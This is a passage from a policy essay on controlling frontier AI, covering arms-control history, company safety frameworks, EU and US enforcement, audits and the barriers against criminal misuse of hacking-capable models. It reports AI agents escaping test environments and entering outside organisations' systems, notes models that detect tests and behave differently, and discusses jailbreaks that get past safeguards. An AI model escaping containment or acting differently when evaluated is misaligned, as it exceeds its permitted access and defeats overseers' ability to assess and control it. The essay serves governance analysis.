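Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaties of the Cold War. They conclude that a limit succeeds only if states want it, because the weapon seems more horrible than useful, and are able to make it work. To make it work, they need a clear rule, a way to observe compliance and few enough countries to reach agreement. They found that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War, whereas the informal Australia Group has coordinated export controls on chemical and biological weapons technology since 1985.

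This supports Deeks's view that a voluntary agreement can be worth having, though not every such agreement will necessarily work. Scharre and Lamberth think states keep to limits mainly because they fear that abandoning them would lead others to do the same.

Arms control is more likely to succeed when a weapon has limited military value, and frontier AI meets this condition less well than any other. States have mostly given up poison gas but not nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but far more useful. Governments that expect AI to transform warfare will class it with nuclear weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that this belief could prevent restraint even if it is exaggerated. The danger of losing control of AI might make it less appealing, much as the risk of infecting one's own troops makes biological weapons less appealing.

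Clear rules are also hard to write. Soldiers on both sides could easily understand "no gas", but "no AI" could cover anything from a weapon to software that schedules maintenance. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets collapsed in wartime. A compute threshold for training is much clearer, though it becomes less useful as algorithms improve. For weapons, Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing limits on features that outsiders can observe. For example, if states feared swarms of intelligent small drones, they could ban all armed small drones, since nobody can tell from outside how intelligent a drone is.

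The small number of parties should make agreement on frontier AI easier, at least for now. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage complicated treaties partly because only two governments had to agree, and American and Chinese companies make nearly all of today's most capable models. But Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. More parties would have to agree as chips and methods spread.

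States can agree to ban a weapon even when the technology behind it has civilian uses. They banned poison gas without giving up the chemical industry. Frontier models are a harder case, because the same model may write software, help design a drug and find flaws in a rival's computer network. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argues that arms control was designed to count and limit weapons, whereas AI rivals compete over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. That is a good objection to treating AI as a weapon, but inspectors can still count chips and factories.

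In 2019, the legal scholar Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history. Norms can slow the spread of a technology once institutions support them, and organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. AI has the experts, but McNamara notes that they are closer to commercial interests than government nuclear scientists were. The third lesson is that many military AI systems will stay prone to "normal accidents", failures caused by a system's complexity even when nobody has been careless. If so, a promise of human control like the one Bessent described may not prevent an accident, even if both countries keep it.

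### Political will and the decline of nuclear treaties

An April 2026 article in IPG-Journal, a German journal of international politics, argues that the main obstacle to AI arms control is a lack of political will. Despite widespread early doubts that the United States and Russia could check each other's nuclear weapons, decades of negotiation led to New START, which allowed inspections of selected weapons without either side opening its whole arsenal. Governments might similarly submit only their most dangerous AI models for testing. The article also argues that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology comes from institutions that states had to build, not from the technology itself. States still argue about how much enrichment Iran should be allowed.

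In 2018 the Chinese company Huawei agreed to technical checks by British security agencies and planned a centre in Brussels where outsiders could examine its source code. Many European countries still rejected its 5G equipment, partly for political reasons and partly because a company can change its software after the inspectors leave.

The case of Iran supports the article's thesis, because the IAEA knows how to account for uranium but a political dispute keeps its inspectors out. The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence against it. Moscow willingly signed a treaty banning such weapons, but continued the programme because nobody could verify compliance. Better technology can also make governments more willing to agree. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles relied on satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

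Political will has since run short even where the methods are well tested. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States had cut its stockpile from about 31,000 nuclear warheads, and Russia from about 40,000, to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House cites the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key reasons. In May the NPT's members ended their five-yearly review without consensus, although the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

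This matters for AI because successful agreements tend to build on earlier ones, as Scharre and Lamberth found. The ban on landmines, for instance, probably helped campaigners win one on cluster munitions. Perry World House thinks concern about AI could also revive cooperation on nuclear risks, and that rules for AI in nuclear forces may be easier to agree on than other limits on either technology. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, which would give such rules some time to become established.

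### Acting before a technology matures

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue for shaping AI before today's choices limit what governments can do later. They point out that leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A company's decision about how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Early action also helps because, as Scharre and Lamberth note, armed forces find it easier to renounce a weapon they do not yet rely on.

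Early bans have a mixed record. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Not all of them renewed the ban in 1907, when aircraft looked more useful, and by the end of the First World War the major powers had bombed one another's cities. Governments also banned shells designed to spread poison gas, so Germany released gas from canisters instead. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has lasted. It covers only lasers meant to blind people permanently, so armies can still dazzle an enemy temporarily and give up little by complying. It also defines the banned weapons by their purpose, which is less likely to go out of date than a technical specification.

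An early AI rule that followed the same pattern might forbid systems designed to attack nuclear command networks. An early limit on general capability would require much more of governments, because they would be giving up benefits whose size nobody yet knows.

In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) explains why governments seldom accept such limits. A country that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but because its rivals are secretive too, it cannot see how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Canfil tested the argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. He concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to suspect that their lead will be short. Mazarr reports that American officials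 believe they can stay ahead in AI. If so, they are unlikely to offer early limits unless they learn that China is closer than they think.

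## Can authorities bind AI companies and stop misuse?

A government that refuses limits on its own AI programme can still impose them on companies. An AI company has owners, assets and a home country whose courts can fine it or stop it from selling a product. Those courts cannot reach many of the people who misuse AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that threats cannot robustly deter terrorists and other non-state actors.

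Governments therefore have to stop most misuse by denial, and they need AI companies to put many of the safeguards in place. A company may neglect its safeguards if they drive away customers or slow it down, unless it is bound to maintain them by its own promises or by an outside authority.

### What companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

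The frameworks had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 it gave Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners. No law required either step. But three leading developers have loosened their frameworks.

| Developer | Change | Stated reason |
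|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do little for society unless every leading developer has them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival's release would already have changed the risk; OpenAI would announce the change and try not to add to the danger |
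| Anthropic, February 2026 | It dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready | A pause by one company would not help if rivals carried on |

All three changes make restraint depend on what rivals do, which is reasonable in an assurance game. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have held back, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they haven't. Besides competition, Anthropic was also responding to its finding that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the company's limits.

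Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the companies write the frameworks themselves, the law gives them a reason to promise less, since weaker commitments are easier to keep.

### A discovery two rivals kept secret

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

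The US government may have pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, but no published order required them to. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to stop. They appear to be continuing the research, since their statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

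The secrecy was responsible, but it cost the companies little, since neither sells attacks on cryptography and both rely on cryptography to protect their own systems. Delaying a model that customers want to buy would cost them far more.

Secrecy may not last either. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that both companies' security could withstand ordinary attackers but not espionage by foreign states. If two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, a third developer may also find them without stealing anything.

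### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

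The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected a safety rule to cost more than that could save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine. Losing access to the EU market is probably the stronger threat, because the company would go on losing sales until it complied.

The first test may be the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission plans to open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They would cover the summer's escapes from test environments, including the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Claude also entered the systems of three organisations after Irregular, a testing partner, mistakenly left the test connected to the real internet, so the Commission may have to decide how far a developer is responsible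 for its contractors. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had so far only requested information.

The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission could also point out that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, not only from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes as failures of risk assessment.

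The official's reading would give companies a reason to contain their agents, but the Commission still could not act on a careless test until something had escaped. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out a larger gap, which is that the Act largely does not cover AI tools that a company builds only for its own use. An intelligence recursion could begin with such tools.

The EU's procedure is fairly open. The Act and the code of practice that explains its duties are public. Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the process is slow. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had not opened a formal case.

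### How a voluntary American system became hard to refuse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

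Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

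The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. The order took effect before any independent body had compared the two accounts.

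The legal basis was also weak, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but its ban covered foreigners from every country. Export law restricts the release of technology, and someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers, not the model's parameters. Commerce could reply that users can still copy a model's abilities by distillation, but it had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

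A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Such challenges are difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company generally has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Such a scale might have helped settle the June dispute.

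OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not think this process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch in July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created the system, but the government now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public may use them. Companies are formally free to refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative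 think tank, agrees with the liberal Center for American Progress. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the arrangement as involuntary preapproval.

The White House denies that it approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. The denial is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6. A company planning a release would be unwise to assume that it won't need permission, though two cases in one month do not prove that every future model will.

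Officials finished the framework in August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The usual argument for secrecy is that published tests would help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. De Mooy replies in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government can publish the threshold and keep the test secret. Export rules have long stated how strong encryption must be to need a licence, without revealing how officials assess it.

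Conner fears that a president could use a secret process to favour friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order responded to a danger or was part of that dispute.

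| Question | EU AI Act | US export-control order | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules public? | Yes, though their reach over research is disputed | The law is, but Commerce published no standard for withdrawing a model | Only the president's order |
| Who tests the evidence? | The Commission, after hearing the company's reply | No independent body before the order took effect | Officials, using a classified test |
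| Can a company appeal? | Yes, to the Court of Justice | Only on narrow grounds | The order creates no right to sue |
| How fast is it? | Months | Hours | Up to 30 days |

An authority may sometimes need to act within hours, because a dangerous model can do damage during a legal dispute. Congress could allow this and still protect companies, for example by making emergency orders expire after two weeks unless a court confirms them. Conner wants a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards and procedure. A mandatory licensing system would need authority from Congress in any case, as Just Security points out.

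### Private inspectors and compulsory audits

Some writers doubt that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. A company that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the company for damages. The bodies would compete to find better methods, under government supervision. They would examine the whole company rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and any threshold for a "frontier" model soon goes out of date.

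Joining would be voluntary, so the scheme depends on how much companies fear lawsuits. If certification costs 3, a company that expects to lose 5 to misuse claims will join, but one that expects to lose only 1, because courts rarely blame developers, will stay out. The private bodies would also need customers, which could make them lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball includes safeguards against this. Even so, because companies could operate without a certificate, the scheme would give nobody the power to block a dangerous release.

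Representative Lori Trahan has suggested a stricter version, which thezvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside AI companies, and they would call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short. The inspectors would know the company well, and public officials would keep the power to punish it.

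Others want compulsory audits before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the June order. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that automate research. For these audits to work, a government would have to set a safety standard, block models that failed it and require companies to report later incidents.

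Large companies might welcome expensive audits that smaller rivals could not afford, though a government could limit the audits to the biggest developers. Auditors paid by the companies might be lenient. Some models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so a good result might prove little. An audit before release comes too late if the danger is a model the company already uses internally.

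Mehta's proposal targets these internal models. It borrows from bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital for riskier lending. Each model would get a risk score equal to the computing power used to train it, multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many outside systems and people it can reach. A model with half the maximum independence and a tenth of the maximum reach would score 5% of its training computing power. Models with higher scores would need stronger safeguards, such as isolation from other networks.

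The summer's escapes show a problem with this score, because an agent in a sealed test has almost no reach until it gets out. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach for all highly capable models. He also proposes a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. Reporting would have to be voluntary at first, because neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the federal centre that tests AI models can compel companies to report incidents.

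### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation argue that every month spent on safety checks lets China catch up. OpenAI warned in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". RANE warned that the June 2026 restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. CEPA, an American think tank, said that shutting off Fable had hurt the people who used it to defend computer networks.

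The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) that abandoning safety rules delivers none of the three benefits its supporters promise.

Abiri disputes the claim that dropping AI rules would bring a country a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so the country would be giving up safety for an advantage that soon disappears. He argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Unregulated models could also weaken security by giving adversaries better tools for propaganda and hacking, and later by helping small groups make biological weapons. If each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both end up more vulnerable, as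 in the prisoner's dilemma.

His first answer is the strongest, although a small gap on standard tests can hide a larger one in difficult work. It also limits what regulation can achieve, because if Chinese developers match an American model within months and publish theirs, American safeguards protect people only for those months. The comparison with cars is weaker because buyers can see the benefit of a cleaner car, whereas an AI company's customers may never know that its safeguards prevented a disaster.

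How much regulation slows AI companies depends on its details. If American companies are six months ahead, a 30-day review shortens their lead in released models to five months. The lead need not shrink further with each release if they keep working on the next model during the review. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during those 30 days, which could slow any research that relies on it. A review that tested the model without restricting its developers would slow them less, though it would leave more opportunities for theft or an accident.

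### One attack and the barriers against it

Suppose a criminal wants an AI agent to break into a hospital's network so that he can demand a ransom.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who users are before giving them access. It may offer its most capable hacking model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Someone who wants to misuse the model can try to get around these checks with a stolen account or through a reseller.

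Next, the model may refuse to help. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic had outside and internal testers attack its safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But the company expects someone eventually will, and doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and stores customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

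A request may not reveal what the user wants. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal can use much the same words to ask a model to find the flaws in a program, though the engineer wants to fix them and the criminal wants to exploit them. A safeguard strict enough to stop every criminal would also stop many defenders, and users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

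If the criminal gets past the safeguards, the company may notice and ban him. Suppose he has a 70% chance of passing the identity check, a 30% chance of getting around the safeguards and a 50% chance of finishing before a ban. His chance of success on one attempt is 10.5%. With ten independent attempts from new accounts, his chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 67%. If stricter checks limit him to two accounts, it is about 20%. Identity checks therefore also make bans more effective, because a banned user finds it harder to come back.

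Prosecution is the last barrier. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. That may deter criminals living in the United States, but it does much less to deter those in countries that will not extradite them. Investigators must also identify the culprit first, which is often the hardest part.

| Barrier | Model run by a company inside the regime | Model run by a company outside it | Open-weight model on the criminal's computer |
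|---|---|---|---|
| User screening | Can exclude many criminals | Depends on the company and its government | None once he has a copy |
| Model safeguards | Block most obvious requests | May be weaker | He can remove them |
| Account ban | Ends access until he finds another account | Only if that company acts | No account to close |
| Prosecution | The company's records may identify him | Its government may withhold the records | Investigators have only traces left elsewhere |

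The first three barriers don't work for open-weight models. Ball notes that someone who has a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards with little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of the best open models, such as competition and open research, probably outweighed the additional risk, but he warned that this could change as models improved.

Western authorities can reach some foreign developers. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so the Commission could fine a Chinese developer or exclude it from the market. Those penalties matter to a developer with European customers, but they don't deter a criminal who has already downloaded its model. China could require its own companies to test models before publishing them, and it has a reason to, since criminals can use the same models against Chinese hospitals. American and European authorities cannot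 compel it to impose that requirement.

If the hospital repairs a flaw in its software, an attacker cannot exploit that flaw with any model, whether Fable or an open-weight one. The June order therefore set up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

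Restrictions on new models can give these defenders time. Suppose trusted partners get a model 30 days before its release, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears six months after the release. Defenders would have about seven months to find and repair flaws before criminals could use such a model without safeguards. Small hospitals may need most of that time, because they often have few security staff and cannot easily switch off medical equipment to update it.
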